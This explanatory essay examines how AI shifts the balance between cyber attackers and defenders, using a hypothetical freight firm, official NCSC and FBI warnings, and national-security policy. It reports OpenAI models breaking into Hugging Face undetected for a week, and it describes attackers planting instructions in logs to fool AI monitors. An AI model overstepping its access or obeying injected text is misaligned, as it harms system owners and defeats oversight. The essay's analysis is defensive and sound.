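Raising the share of fixed flaws from 50% to 98% makes Harrow much safer against the weaker attacker. If AI then makes attackers ten times better at finding flaws, the risk rises again to 63%. To bring it back to 10%, defenders would have to fix 99.8% of the flaws, which leaves an average of one unfixed flaw for every five systems like Harrow's.

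If both sides use equally good tools, so that p and q are always equal, the chance of at least one usable flaw is 63% or more whenever both sides find between 1% and 99% of flaws. It drops to 10% only when both find 99.9%. Harrow could therefore be well past Garfinkel and Dafoe's turning point, with fewer zero-days every year, and still be almost as easy to break into as before.

### What the model leaves out

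The calculation is too pessimistic if attackers and defenders tend to find the same flaws. Suppose two flaws are left. If attackers find each one half the time, they find at least one 75% of the time. But defenders usually fix the easy flaws first, so the last two are probably hard to find. If attackers with similar tools find each of these only 5% of the time, their chance of finding at least one falls to about 10%.

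Garfinkel and Dafoe suggested in 2019 that automated tools might find the same flaws as each other more often than human hackers do, which would favour defenders. Anthropic's Firefox test gives this some support, because Mythos Preview nearly always chose the same two flaws to exploit. But this evidence comes from one model, and an attacker with a better model than the defender's may find flaws that the defender's model misses.

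Many attacks also need several flaws, because modern systems have layers of protection. If an attacker in the table's third row needed any three flaws instead of one, the chance of success would fall from 63% to 8%. An extra layer of protection is therefore worth adding even if it has flaws of its own.

New code helps attackers because it can add new flaws. Suppose Harrow's programmers add four flaws to the booking website each month, and a monthly AI scan removes half of the flaws present. The number of flaws will settle at eight just before each scan and four just after, so the site will never be free of them. If Harrow also scans new code before release and catches 90% of the new flaws, both numbers fall by a factor of ten.

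New models, like new code, can give defenders more flaws to fix. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) points out that any unchanging system has a finite number of vulnerabilities, but nobody knows the number, and defenders can fix only those that someone can find. If Harrow's suppliers have fixed 98 of the 100 findable flaws and a new model makes 20 subtler ones findable, the share they have fixed falls to 82%, even though the software hasn't changed.

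### The race to install the patch

A fix helps Harrow only if Harrow installs it before attackers turn the patch into an exploit. Suppose Harrow installs updates once a month and patches come out at random times. A patch then waits 15 days on average. If attackers need three weeks to build an exploit, Harrow usually installs the patch first and is at risk for an average of little more than a day per patch. If they need one day, the average rises to 14 days. Weekly updates would cut that to about two and a half days, and daily updates would eliminate it.

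In May 2025 the NCSC's *UK critical systems at increased risk from 'digital divide'* forecast that AI would almost certainly shorten the time between a flaw's disclosure and its exploitation. Since then, GLM-5.3's Firefox exploits and the attacker's server that Google found have shown that AI can build attacks from patches, but not how long attackers typically take. GPT-6 Astra's attack on a browser took 41 hours, which is a rough guide, and the work should usually be faster when a patch shows where the flaw is. However, Astra failed on most of the newly published V8 flaws that OpenAI gave it, so many patches may not lead to an exploit.

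Installation times vary even more. A browser can update itself within hours. Large organisations take longer because they test updates first in case one breaks something, as Schneier on Security explains. According to *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), software in critical infrastructure can go without patches for years or decades. Some of it runs machines that have to keep running, some has to work with other old software, and some comes from companies that no longer exist.

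Testing an update first is sensible if the machine is hard for attackers to reach. Suppose that one update in 200 would stop Harrow's lorries for a day, at a cost of $20,000. Installing every update immediately would cost an average of $100 per update. Testing for a week first avoids that cost but leaves the flaw open in the meantime. If a break-in would cost $500,000, testing is worthwhile only if the chance of a break-in through that flaw that week is below one in 5,000. That may be true of a machine with no internet connection, but probably not of the booking website once an exploit exists.

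### The backlog

Somebody has to write a patch before Harrow can install it. If a maintenance team can fix 40 flaws a week and AI tools report 50, the backlog grows by ten a week. After a year there are 520 unfixed flaws, and a new report has to wait 13 weeks if the team takes them in order.

We can't tell from the number of fixes released whether such a backlog is growing. The Linux kernel project's thousand-plus fixes in a month could mean that its maintainers are clearing their backlog or falling further behind. As for the teams that install fixes, a reader of Schneier's blog wrote in April 2026 that they were already overwhelmed by thousands of outstanding vulnerabilities and couldn't install fixes as fast as others discovered flaws. This is only one person's complaint, but many more patches have come out since.

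In May 2026 the NCSC urged organisations to prepare for a "patch wave". Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Warns of an AI-Fuelled “Vulnerability Patch Wave”* reports that the agency advised them to start with devices at the edge of the network and work inwards. The agency also recommended automatic updates and "hot patching", which updates a program without restarting it. But Security Affairs' *AI speeds flaw discovery, forcing rapid updates, UK NCSC warns* reports that the agency said patching won't always be enough, because some old products no longer receive patches and their owners will have to replace them or get support restored.

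The patch wave can make some defenders safer while putting others in more danger. When Microsoft fixes a flaw that no attacker knows about, customers who update immediately benefit. Those who don't may be worse off than before, because attackers can learn of the flaw from the patch.

### Defenders' advantages and burdens

Software makers have some large advantages over attackers. They have the source code, know what the software is supposed to do, and often get the best models early. Their fixes also last. *How Dangerous Is Anthropic’s Mythos AI?* (Schneier on Security, May 2026) points out that the flaws Mozilla fixed in Firefox "will never again be available to attackers", which is true for anyone who runs an up-to-date Firefox. Defenders can also share the cost of searching for flaws, although attackers can spread their costs too, by using one exploit on many victims.

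Much of Harrow's risk comes from things that Microsoft and Mozilla can't fix. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* is about "trailing-edge" organisations, which lag behind the leading firms in security. They benefit when Apple or Google improves its products, but many also have homegrown software and unusual set-ups that need their own investment. At Harrow, the booking website needs that investment. The NCSC's *Cyber chief*, from November 2026, says "tech on the cheap" has left longstanding weaknesses for AI to uncover.

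Better software would also not prevent many break-ins. Axios' *Companies don't need advanced AI to defend against AI-powered hacks* cites Verizon figures showing that at least a fifth of the previous year's incidents hit companies with fewer than 1,000 employees, and that about a quarter of those attacks exploited a vulnerability. Even with flawless software, these companies could still have suffered roughly three quarters of the attacks.

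### Can AI do the repairs?

AI could shorten the backlog by writing patches as well as finding flaws. In February 2026, Zhuo and colleagues listed a best score of 22.3% on a benchmark for patching security flaws, compared with 78.8% on ordinary programming repairs. AI has probably become much better at writing patches since then, as its CyberGym scores have also improved a lot.

Still, repairs may remain harder than attacks. An exploit has to work only once, and the attacker can see whether it did, while a patch has to close the hole completely without breaking anything customers rely on, and no set of tests covers every customer. If a project accepted 1,000 AI-written fixes a month and 2% of them broke something, its users would face 20 new faults every month. Schneier on Security's April essay also says that patching often needs more holistic testing and understanding than finding a flaw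 does, and suggests that AI could help by building a copy of a customer's system and trying updates there first.

In a more ambitious version, which Schneier calls a self-healing network, AI agents would continuously look for flaws in a company's software and repair them without waiting for the supplier. Suppliers now decide when to release patches, and their licences would have to change. If an agent at Harrow altered the scheduling software and lorries went to the wrong depots, the supplier would presumably refuse to take the blame. A commenter on the April essay says that safety-critical products must also go through a heavy approval process before a patch, and expects changing those rules to take years.

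Memory-safe code avoids some flaws altogether. In older languages such as C, a program can read or write outside the piece of memory set aside for a task, and many of the most powerful exploits start with this kind of mistake. Languages such as Rust prevent most of these errors automatically. Suppose 70 of Harrow's 100 flaws are memory errors and rewriting the software removes them all. If attackers find 50% of flaws and defenders fix 98%, the chance that attackers have at least one usable flaw falls from 63% to 26%.

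Rewriting old software in Rust used to be too expensive for most companies, but AI could make it much cheaper. The new version would still have to behave like the old one, including in ways that nobody wrote down, and an AI could introduce new mistakes while translating. Rust also doesn't prevent a programmer from forgetting to check whether a customer is allowed to see an order, or stop an attacker from using a stolen password. Some flaws in browser engines such as V8 are in the machine code that the engine generates as it runs, which Rust's checks don't cover.

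Memory-safe languages are a clear improvement for new software, and there is little reason to wait for better AI before adopting them. For existing software, it makes sense to first rewrite programs that read files or messages from strangers, since attackers can reach those most easily. Harrow's old equipment will benefit least, because nobody is likely to rewrite software for a device whose maker has gone out of business.

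### Who wins in the long run?

Schneier expects a dangerous transition, but he thinks the "endgame gives AI-enhanced defenders advantages over AI-enhanced attackers". In the short term, he expects attackers to use newly found flaws while many systems go unpatched, and he says finding and exploiting a flaw seems easier than finding and fixing one. But AI is also getting better at writing code. Once developers routinely use it to find and fix flaws before release, he expects new software to have far fewer of them.

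He had sounded gloomier the previous October, when he wrote *Autonomous AI Hacking and the Future of Cybersecurity* for Schneier on Security with Heather Adkins and Gadi Evron. They thought the balance had long favoured attackers and AI might tip it completely. They also described stages by which defence might catch up. AI would first make individual researchers more productive, then companies would routinely hunt for flaws, later they would build the search into software development, and finally networks would become self-healing. They called all of this speculation, but the first stage has clearly arrived, and companies such as Mozilla have at least started on the second.

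*Superintelligence Strategy* argues that attackers have a lasting advantage in critical infrastructure because flaws are patched late or never, and that AI will let even novices find them automatically. It accepts that frequently updated software such as Chrome can be more resilient.

Both sides expect well-maintained software to do better than old equipment, so the main question is how long the old equipment stays in use. If a company replaces a random tenth of its machines each year, about 35% of today's machines will still be in use in ten years. Better AI doesn't make equipment such as a water company's pumps wear out faster. A reader of Schneier's May essay suggested making suppliers issue one last patch for unsupported products, or legally forcing owners to shut the products down. That patch would help for a while, but the next model might find flaws it didn't fix.

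Once software gets harder to break, as Schneier expects, attackers can also turn to tricking people, which AI-generated fakes already make easier. This somewhat weakens his long-run case, because a firm with excellent software can still employ a clerk who believes a fake call from her manager. But defenders only need to make attacks unprofitable, and better software takes away some of the cheapest methods.

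Schneier's forecast is convincing for browsers, cloud services and other products whose makers can update them quickly. But attackers could keep their advantage over factories, hospitals and small firms with old machines well into the 2030s, unless the owners pay to replace or isolate those machines.

### Using AI to defend a network

AI can also help protect software that nobody has fixed yet. AISI's *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence* says that defenders can use AI to harden systems and improve threat detection. Hardening can be as simple as asking a model to check Harrow's settings for accounts with more rights than they need.

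Zhuo and colleagues want defenders to train agents to attack. They would confine these agents to audited cyber ranges and use the findings to train separate agents that only defend. Testing defences with realistic attacks is sensible, but the separation may be hard to maintain, because an agent that can recognise an attack has some of the information needed to carry one out. Somebody could also steal the attacking agent.

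Defenders often don't need the newest model. Phil Venables, a former security chief at Google Cloud, told Axios that companies without Mythos could run an ordinary GPT, Claude or Gemini model on their own code and find plenty of flaws. AISLE, which uses a mixture of models, found six of 18 recently disclosed flaws in curl, while Mythos Preview found one. This shows that cheaper tools can find flaws that others have missed, though it's a fair comparison only if both searched the same code with similar effort.

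The NCSC post *One does not simply defend agentically* says in its summary that defenders can't use AI in the same way attackers can. An obvious reason is that an attacker's agent can crash a machine and try another, whereas a defender's agent is working on systems that the company needs. At two in the morning, Harrow could reasonably let an AI monitor disconnect a clerk's computer, because a false alarm would do almost no harm, but a false alarm that shut down the scheduling server would leave lorries standing in the yard.

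Attackers can also try to fool an AI monitor. The logs and emails it reads may include text written by attackers, some of it containing instructions meant for the AI. Schneier says it is unclear whether anyone will ever fully solve this problem. The monitor should therefore have no more power over Harrow's network than it needs, and Harrow should keep a separate record of the monitor's actions where it has no access.

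### The advice of 1 December 2026

When AISI published its Zero Energy results, the NCSC told organisations to reassess their risks. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* reports that the agency considers any risk analysis from 2025 or earlier probably out of date. A company that decided two years ago to accept the risk of an old server may have been right at the time, but its decision assumed less capable attackers.

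The agency thought it "possible – perhaps likely" that the newest models could compromise some British company networks, particularly those that don't meet official security standards, but it expected such attacks to be detectable. It said the test didn't prove AI could reliably break into any hardened organisation.

The first priority is to expose less to the internet. The NCSC wants organisations to disconnect anything that doesn't need to be online and put many other systems behind a login service or a company VPN (a private connection for authorised users). They should know what stays exposed, maintain it promptly, watch it for suspicious activity, and be able to isolate and recover it.

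For Harrow, disconnecting old services may work better than searching for more flaws. If it cuts the number of flaws that outsiders can reach from 100 to 20, the 63% risk in the earlier example falls to 18%. To get the same result by repairs alone, defenders would have to fix 99.6% of the flaws. Disconnecting a forgotten server takes an afternoon and doesn't require anyone to know what is wrong with it.

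The NCSC also asks organisations to patch internet-facing systems "within hours (rather than days)". If Harrow can't scan, patch or monitor such a system, it should plan to replace or remove the system, and meanwhile assume that somebody may already have broken in. With two hundred employees, Harrow can probably meet this standard only by turning on automatic updates or paying a supplier to run the booking website. If it uses a supplier, the supplier's patching speed would matter more than its own.

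The models in Zero Energy started with a foothold inside the network, so it is evidence about what happens after an attacker gets in, not about whether a smaller internet presence keeps AI out. If an attacker with a foothold can take over a well-built network in a day, preventing that foothold matters more than it used to, which is why defenders are advised to protect the network's edge.

The NCSC recommends passkeys wherever possible. A passkey is a login secret stored on the user's device that works only with the genuine site, so the user can't accidentally type it into a fake one. Where passkeys aren't available, the NCSC recommends a second login check, especially for administrators and people working remotely. It also advises organisations to remove unsupported software, keep tested backups and practise their response to a break-in.

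The NCSC says that none of this advice is new, but Martin reports that AI-assisted attacks leave less margin for error to organisations that neglect the basics. Harrow can't postpone the work for as long as it once could, and more of the work should prepare it for an attack that succeeds. In Expert Insights' *Frontier AI Models Are An Opportunity For Security Teams To “Get Ahead” Of Threats*, the NCSC's Chichester says that every organisation has systems it can't patch, and that rehearsing an incident is the most useful thing it can do. Harrow could rehearse by spending a Saturday running the lorries from a printed schedule while the staff restore the server from a backup. If the backup doesn't work, they can fix it before a real attack.

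## What would it mean for national security?

A criminal gang that attacks Harrow Freight wants money. A foreign government might instead want Harrow's delivery records for army bases, or want to stop its lorries in the week that troops need supplies. Large states could already do such things with trained hackers and patience. AI makes these operations cheaper and faster, and lets more countries and gangs carry out some of them. It is much less certain whether AI also makes war more likely.

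### Two official warnings

The Five Eyes are an intelligence-sharing alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. On 22 June 2026, the heads of six of their cyber security agencies, two of them American, issued a joint call to action, NSA's *Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Statement* (2026). They wrote that assumptions about cyber risk "can become outdated in months, not years", and that they expected leading models to surpass the industry's expectations.

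The agencies gave no figures or cases to support this, and most of their advice to company leaders was familiar. But they know a good deal about what attackers can do, because the National Security Agency (NSA), America's electronic spying agency, and some of the other agencies' parent organisations also break into foreign networks. Less than six months later, two OpenAI models had beaten AISI's hardest range, which supports the warning about months.

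The second warning came on 5 December, in the FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026). "Super Intelligence" in the title means AI, not machines smarter than people. It became the federal government's preferred term that September, as Compton (2026) reported in *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*. The FBI said that attackers had used AI since at least October in campaigns against several critical infrastructure sectors worldwide, including government and law enforcement.

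When the FBI warned of AI cyberattacks on the U.S. government, it identified no culprits and announced no arrests, according to Skinner's *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* (2026). ThreatRoundup's *FBI* (2026) adds that the bureau named no victims, gave no count of incidents, and described attacks in which people still chose the targets. Earlier that week, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which defends civilian government networks, said it had responded to "numerous" such attacks. The two agencies' accounts are good evidence that the attacks are widespread, but not that they have done serious damage.

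### Espionage at scale

A spy agency that wants a foreign ministry's mail needs people to find a way in, people to keep the access, and analysts to read what comes back. AI can do part of each job. If it does a share a of the work, the same staff can run

1 / (1 − a)

times as many operations. IAPS puts the share at 80 to 90% for the Chinese state-sponsored campaign that Anthropic disclosed in 2025, which would mean five to ten times as many operations. At 99% it would be a hundred times, so most of the gain comes from automating the last few tasks.

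The 80 to 90% is Anthropic's estimate, and it may be a share of tasks rather than working time. If people kept the slow jobs, such as choosing targets and checking results, AI saved less time than the figure suggests. Still, IAPS reports that the lone attacker who used AI against Mexican government agencies took hundreds of millions of citizens' records in under two months. Few spy agencies could have read that much by hand, but a model can search it for a particular official's address or debts.

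Classified US systems are better guarded, but a US official said that Mythos found flaws in them too during an authorised exercise (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic's Mythos found flaws in classified US systems during a government test*). A foreign spy would first need a way into those systems, so Mythos alone wouldn't be enough to read American secrets. But a bribed employee or a compromised supplier with access could do more harm than before.

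More spying also increases an agency's risk of being caught. An agency that breaks into ten times as many ministries gives defenders ten times as many chances to notice its methods, and one discovery can expose its other break-ins. A careful agency might therefore use AI to choose better targets rather than to break into more of them.

### Prepared access to power, water and communications

A state can break into a power company in peacetime, learn how its network works, and wait for a crisis. It could then cut the power to slow an army's movements or frighten the public. American agencies said in early 2024 that a Chinese state group known as Volt Typhoon had broken into American energy, water, transport and communications networks to prepare for such attacks, and had stayed in some of them for at least five years.

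AI makes it cheaper to break into many utilities and map their networks, and utilities are slow to patch flaws. IAPS cites a survey in which only 15% of organisations with industrial equipment installed patches at least monthly. The survey comes from TXOne Networks, which sells security products for such equipment and so has an interest in gloomy results. The finding is still plausible, because patching often means stopping the machinery. When IAPS wrote in April, Project Glasswing also seemed to have left out the main makers of industrial controls, such as Siemens and Rockwell.

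IAPS also reports that the average time from a flaw's disclosure to its exploitation fell from 2.3 years in 2018 to 20 hours in April 2026. The real fall is probably smaller. If the latest average covers flaws disclosed in 2026, it leaves out any that take attackers more than four months to exploit, because those attacks hadn't happened yet.

AI may make it harder for intruders to stay hidden in a network for years. If a utility has a 1% chance each month of finding an intruder, the intruder has a 55% chance of remaining undetected for five years. If AI monitoring raises the monthly chance to 5%, the chance of remaining undetected that long falls to about 5%. Faster detection is good for the utility in peacetime, but it could be dangerous in a crisis, because a state that expects to lose its access soon has a reason to use it early.

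A state with enough computing power may not need access prepared in advance. IAPS expects such states to search for flaws in a chosen target's software on demand, and future agents to launch operations that now take months to prepare. Defenders would have no intruder to find beforehand. But the attackers would have to learn an unfamiliar plant during a crisis, and no one has shown that models can cause planned physical damage. Short-notice attacks are much more likely to be used to cut off billing systems, phone networks or hauliers such as Harrow.

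### Smaller states and criminal groups

Large agencies have had an advantage because they could train hundreds of hackers and pay for zero-days. Open-weight models now give anyone some of that skill, a few months after the best closed models do.

The tools spread quickly as well. The FBI's warning centres on an open-source program for testing networks, which ThreatRoundup says attackers were abusing within weeks of its release in July. The code-sharing site GitHub removed it on 8 October. By 24 November, a search had found 8,427 of its control panels exposed to the internet, 7,596 of which had first appeared after the removal. Many of the people running them may be researchers or legitimate testers, but the removal didn't stop the program from spreading.

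AI will make smaller states better at cyberattacks, but not necessarily relative to their rivals. Many could already buy hacking tools from private companies, and a large state with AI can run far more agents than a small one. A small state also needs to know which of a neighbour's systems matter. It can gain most against countries that never had good defences, where a modest improvement in attack may be enough.

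Zero-days may also lose some of their value. IAPS points out that knowing about a flaw is less of an advantage if many groups can find it. That would hurt the large agencies with the biggest collections.

### Who did it?

Investigators often recognise a hacking group by its private tools, habits and mistakes. If they initially think there is a 50% chance that a particular state is responsible, finding a tool nine times as common in that state's attacks as in everyone else's raises the odds from 1:1 to 9:1, or 90%. Finding a free program that all attackers use equally often leaves the odds at 1:1.

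AI pushes attackers towards that second case by letting them share public tools or write new ones for every attack. The FBI published a long list of network addresses that attackers had used, but warned that cloud providers reassign such addresses, so some on the list may now belong to innocent users.

Governments can also identify attackers through intercepted calls, informants and payments. A group that hacks with a company's hosted model, instead of running an open one itself, leaves a record of its requests with that company, which is how Anthropic could describe the 2025 campaign in detail. So AI may make it harder for private investigators to identify attackers, with less effect on the largest spy agencies. But a government that relies on secret evidence may struggle to persuade its allies or the public of who was responsible.

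Even when investigators know who launched an attack, it may be unclear who is responsible for what the AI did. *Direct Causation in International Humanitarian Law* (Saito, Godsoe and Phan, 2026) examines this question for civilians in wartime. Civilians lose their protection from attack while they take a direct part in the fighting. Under Red Cross guidance from 2009, a civilian's act counts as direct participation only if it causes the harm in one step or is an integral part of a concrete, coordinated operation that does.

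Civilians already join in cyber wars. The IT Army of Ukraine gathered about 300,000 subscribers within weeks of Russia's invasion in 2022. A volunteer who uses a model to write an attack program and then runs it clearly takes part, as does one who approves an agent's steps one at a time. But Saito and colleagues argue that a volunteer who gives a team of agents a broad goal and leaves them to pursue it fails both tests for taking part, because the agents make the decisions that cause the harm and no other people are involved. The law would then treat the volunteer like a maker of weapons rather than a user of them.

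Laying a mine counts as direct participation, even though the mine also does its harm after the person who laid it has left. Saito and colleagues think the difference is that the person who lays a mine fixes in advance what it will do. I doubt a government under attack would accept that distinction if the volunteer had named the target. Either way, their practical suggestion to record how much of an operation people decided before launching it is useful. None of the existing AI governance schemes they examine requires this.

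### Acting before officials can decide

GPT-6.2 Astra's run on Zero Energy took five hours. If an attack moved that fast, a government that needs a day to establish what has happened would still be gathering facts long after the attack had finished, so defenders have to automate too. The FBI advises organisations to let their systems cancel stolen passwords and cut off infected machines automatically, and to have people review those actions afterwards.

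The danger grows if a government also lets software hit back by disabling the servers an attacker is using, because those servers may be in a third country or belong to a hospital that the attacker hacked first. The hospital's government might then respond.

Officials can also misread what they see. An intruder who wants to copy a power company's files takes many of the same early steps as one who wants to shut the company down. Ordinary failures can also look like attacks. Skinner describes widespread outages in the autumn of 2026 that affected Microsoft platforms and the NSA, among others. Officials attributed most of them to technical faults, although the Agriculture Department reported a security incident. During a confrontation with another state, officials might not have waited to learn the cause.

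AI adds the risk of an attack that no government ordered. When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI didn't know for a week. If the models had broken into a Chinese ministry instead, Chinese investigators might have traced the attack to an American company and wrongly concluded that the US government had ordered it.

Governments usually have time to decide how to respond to a cyberattack, though. Leaders may feel they have only minutes to respond to a missile attack because it can destroy their country's ability to retaliate. Hacking a water company doesn't threaten that ability, so officials can wait a week and still respond. Attacks on the systems that control nuclear weapons or warn of missiles are the exception, and that risk is the best reason to keep AI agents away from those systems. Faster attacks on other targets make confusion more likely, but they don't force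 anyone to escalate.

### Theft of the models themselves

A state that steals a leading model's weights gets the model's abilities without paying to train it, and can remove its safeguards. The state can also use the stolen model to study the developer's next model or to help steal it.

If a model's weights fill a terabyte, a thief could copy them over a connection of 100 megabits a second in about 22 hours. If the company's network lets only one gigabyte a day leave the machines that hold the weights, copying them takes nearly three years, and somebody may notice in that time. Such a limit is hard to get around by hacking alone, though a bribed employee could carry the weights out on a disk.

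Anthropic delayed its next model partly to protect its weights better, so it evidently considers theft a serious risk. It is less clear how much a thief would gain. If open-weight models reach the same level four to seven months later, a stolen copy would give the thief a lead of that length. That could be valuable in a war, or if the public doesn't yet know what the model can do. The thief would also need chips to run the model at scale, and couldn't improve the copy without training it further. But a rival that stole every new model would never be far behind the developer.

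### Would rivals sabotage each other's AI projects?

Deterrence means persuading an enemy not to attack, either because the attack would probably fail or because retaliation would do the enemy too much harm. Cheap AI attacks weaken the threat of retaliation, as does doubt about who launched them. *Superintelligence Strategy*, a 2025 paper by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Scale AI founder Alexandr Wang, proposes a different kind of deterrence, aimed at the development of AI.

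Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang describe a form of deterrence they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. They argue that a state with a large lead in superintelligent AI could dominate the others, or lose control of the system and endanger everyone. Its rivals would spy on the project and sabotage it before either happened, at first with secret cyberattacks and as a last resort by bombing data centres. Since each state knows this, none should expect a race for dominance to succeed. Hendrycks and his co-authors think this already roughly describes the position of the great powers, and that clearer rules about escalation would make it safer.

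States would probably consider sabotage, and better AI hackers give them better means of doing it. Critics doubt that the result would be stable.

AI progress is harder to recognise than a nuclear explosion because it is gradual and mostly hidden. Suppose that 10 of 100 projects are dangerous, and that spies correctly judge 90% of the dangerous projects and 90% of the harmless ones. They will flag nine dangerous projects and nine harmless ones, so half of any sabotage based on their judgments will hit harmless projects. Even 90% may be optimistic, since AISI had permission to test Mythos Preview and still underestimated the released model when it had only an earlier checkpoint.

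Sabotage may also achieve little. Spoiling a rival's training run might set back its progress by only days, which is what the AI Futures Project estimated for Anthropic's six-week delay. Bombing its data centres would cause a longer delay, but threatening to bomb a nuclear-armed state is either a bluff or extremely dangerous.

Defenders of the idea can reply that sabotage needn't work perfectly, since even the fear of it would make a secret race less attractive. That seems fair when states have similar abilities, but the argument is weaker if one side's AI already makes its own data centres much harder to attack and its rival's easier. The proposal is convincing as a prediction that rivals will interfere with one another's AI projects, but it's a poor reason to expect this interference to keep the peace.

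### Companies with abilities that governments lack

Mythos Preview came from a company trying to build a generally capable model. A spy agency that wanted to match it alone would have to build a leading AI company, so it has to rely on models that companies build.

The NSA reportedly used Mythos despite a federal ban on Anthropic's technology. The ban came after the Pentagon declared the company a "supply-chain risk" in a dispute over the use of its models for mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. In June, the *Financial Times* reported that about half a dozen Anthropic engineers were working inside the NSA. Ferreira (2026), in *NSA using Claude Mythos for 'offensive cyber operations,' report claims*, relays the newspaper's claim that the agency was using the model for offensive operations. A Ukrainian account of the same report, by Сизов (2026), in *АНБ готує Anthropic Mythos для використання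 в кіберопераціях*, says it is unclear whether Mythos played an active part in any hacking.

Government defenders had to wait longer for Mythos Preview than Anthropic's launch partners. CISA got full access around 10 June, two months after the partners, according to *CISA now has full Mythos Preview access, people familiar say* (DiMolfetta, 2026). Other agencies didn't know how to get or use the model, according to *Lack of White House guidance has complicated agency Mythos adoption* (Kelley and DiMolfetta, 2026). Later that month, even parts of the NSA lost access to the newer Mythos 5 after the White House imposed limits (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits*).

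A company in this position can refuse work it considers wrong, as Anthropic did over surveillance and weapons. Some people will find that reassuring, and others will object that nobody elected the company. The government can respond with strong pressure, including through contracts and export rules. The events of 2026 suggest that such disputes can leave a country's own defenders without the best tools, whoever is right.

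### Washington, London and Beijing

America's main response is an executive order of 2 June 2026, printed as the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It works in three steps:

1. Officials build a classified benchmark of AI models' hacking abilities.
2. The director of the NSA uses it to decide which models are "covered frontier models".
3. Developers may choose to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get it.

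The order rules out compulsory licensing. It also sets up a clearinghouse to coordinate the search for flaws and the release of patches, and tells officials to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get defensive tools. According to A&O Shearman's *Trump administration issues executive order on AI and cybersecurity*, earlier drafts had a 90-day window, and the cut to 30 days was a compromise between officials focused on security and those opposed to regulation. Thirty days is long enough to evaluate a model, since AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra on its hardest range in four days, but too short to fix much of the software that the model can break.

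Christopher Koopman, who runs the Abundance Institute, objects in Breaking Defense (2026) that a company can refuse to take part but can't see or contest the NSA's benchmark. Other parts of the scheme are also secret. The large companies agreed to it in August, but Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reported that the administration would not publish the thresholds or the list of trusted partners, and CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* found the framework still unpublished on 10 September. Hiding the test tasks makes sense because developers could train on them and attackers could learn from them. It's harder to see why the rules for choosing partners need to be secret.

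Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the framework covers only closed models. Officials can download and test an open model once it is released, but by then nobody can recall it, so testing before release would be more useful for open models than for closed ones. Leaving out open models fits the administration's wish for American open models to become a leading choice worldwide, which Nextgov/FCW's *Top cyber official wants US open-source AI adopted worldwide* (2026) describes.

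American agencies have also competed over who tests AI models. CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, had completed more than 40 evaluations by May, according to the Miami Herald. It already had agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic, and PYMNTS's *Tech Giants Open Frontier AI Models to Federal National Security Tests* reports that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI then signed up. But Nextgov/FCW's *Anticipated executive order could give NSA a role* (2026) described a dispute between Commerce and the spy agencies, and the June order gave the NSA the deciding role. DiMolfetta's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (2026) reports that by August the NSA's deputy director wanted access to "all" the models.

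Senator Budd's office asks in its *CAISI Letter* (2026) about reports that CAISI was ordered to stop publishing its results. But CAISI and AISI later published a joint assessment of Kimi K3, a Chinese model. If CAISI publishes results only for foreign models, American companies will know less about the models they are most likely to face or use.

Britain has been more open about its testing. AISI publishes many of its results, and the NCSC turns them into advice. Britain's weakness is that it depends on American companies and the American government. While the US government's June export order was in force, nobody outside Anthropic could count on having access to the company's newest models.

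China requires more from developers on paper. SecureWorld's *Trump AI Executive Order Gives NSA Classified Role Over Frontier Models* quotes Collin Hogue-Spears of the software security company Black Duck, who notes China has required filings for generative AI services since 2023. He also argues that an American president couldn't impose compulsory review without Congress. His employer sells security products, but others can check his legal claim. China's filing rule hasn't stopped Chinese companies from releasing the strongest open hacking models. IAPS says China channels newly discovered flaws to the state, which either reports them to the software's makers or keeps them for attacks. As AI finds more flaws, the state will have more to choose from.

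### Four policies

People who want to restrict the strongest models argue that every month before a comparable open model appears lets defenders fix more software, as Project Glasswing's members did. IAPS also wants the United States to keep its controls on AI chip exports, because attackers need chips to run models as well as to train them. This is a good argument for using chip controls against a rival state that hopes to run thousands of agents at once, but they do little against a gang that needs only one rented server.

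Others would get the models to defenders faster. IAPS proposes a version of Glasswing for industrial equipment, run by national laboratories, and funding for volunteers who maintain open-source software. This is the policy least likely to be regretted, because a water company that has fixed its security flaws is safer whether AI progress speeds up or stalls. But a rural utility with one technician may already know about more flaws than it can fix, so it needs staff and new equipment at least as much as a better model.

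A third camp wants stronger national attack capabilities. A country that can break into its enemies' networks may learn of an attack in advance, shut down the attackers' servers, or credibly threaten to retaliate. But to keep using a flaw abroad, an agency must leave it unrepaired at home. Suppose an agency holds 20 zero-days. If rivals have a 5% chance of finding each one within a year, they will find one on average. If AI raises the chance to 50%, they will find ten on average. So the case for reporting flaws instead of hoarding them gets stronger as everyone's models improve. The American clearinghouse could face this conflict because the Treasury runs it in consultation with the NSA, which also needs flaws for its own operations.

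The fourth camp would slow development itself. Its best argument is that replacing old industrial equipment takes years, while new models arrive every few months. But it is hard to get rivals to slow down too, and to check that they have. A slowdown also does nothing about models that people have already downloaded. Governments may find it easier to agree on a pause in one dangerous subject than on a general one. In early December 2026, the press reported that the NSA had asked American AI companies to pause or narrow their research on cryptography. DiMolfetta (2026), in *NSA is teaming up with AI companies to tackle foreign spying threats*, writes that the agency did not say whether it had made the request. Such a pause would give banks and governments more time to replace weak encryption, provided nobody elsewhere found the same weaknesses first.
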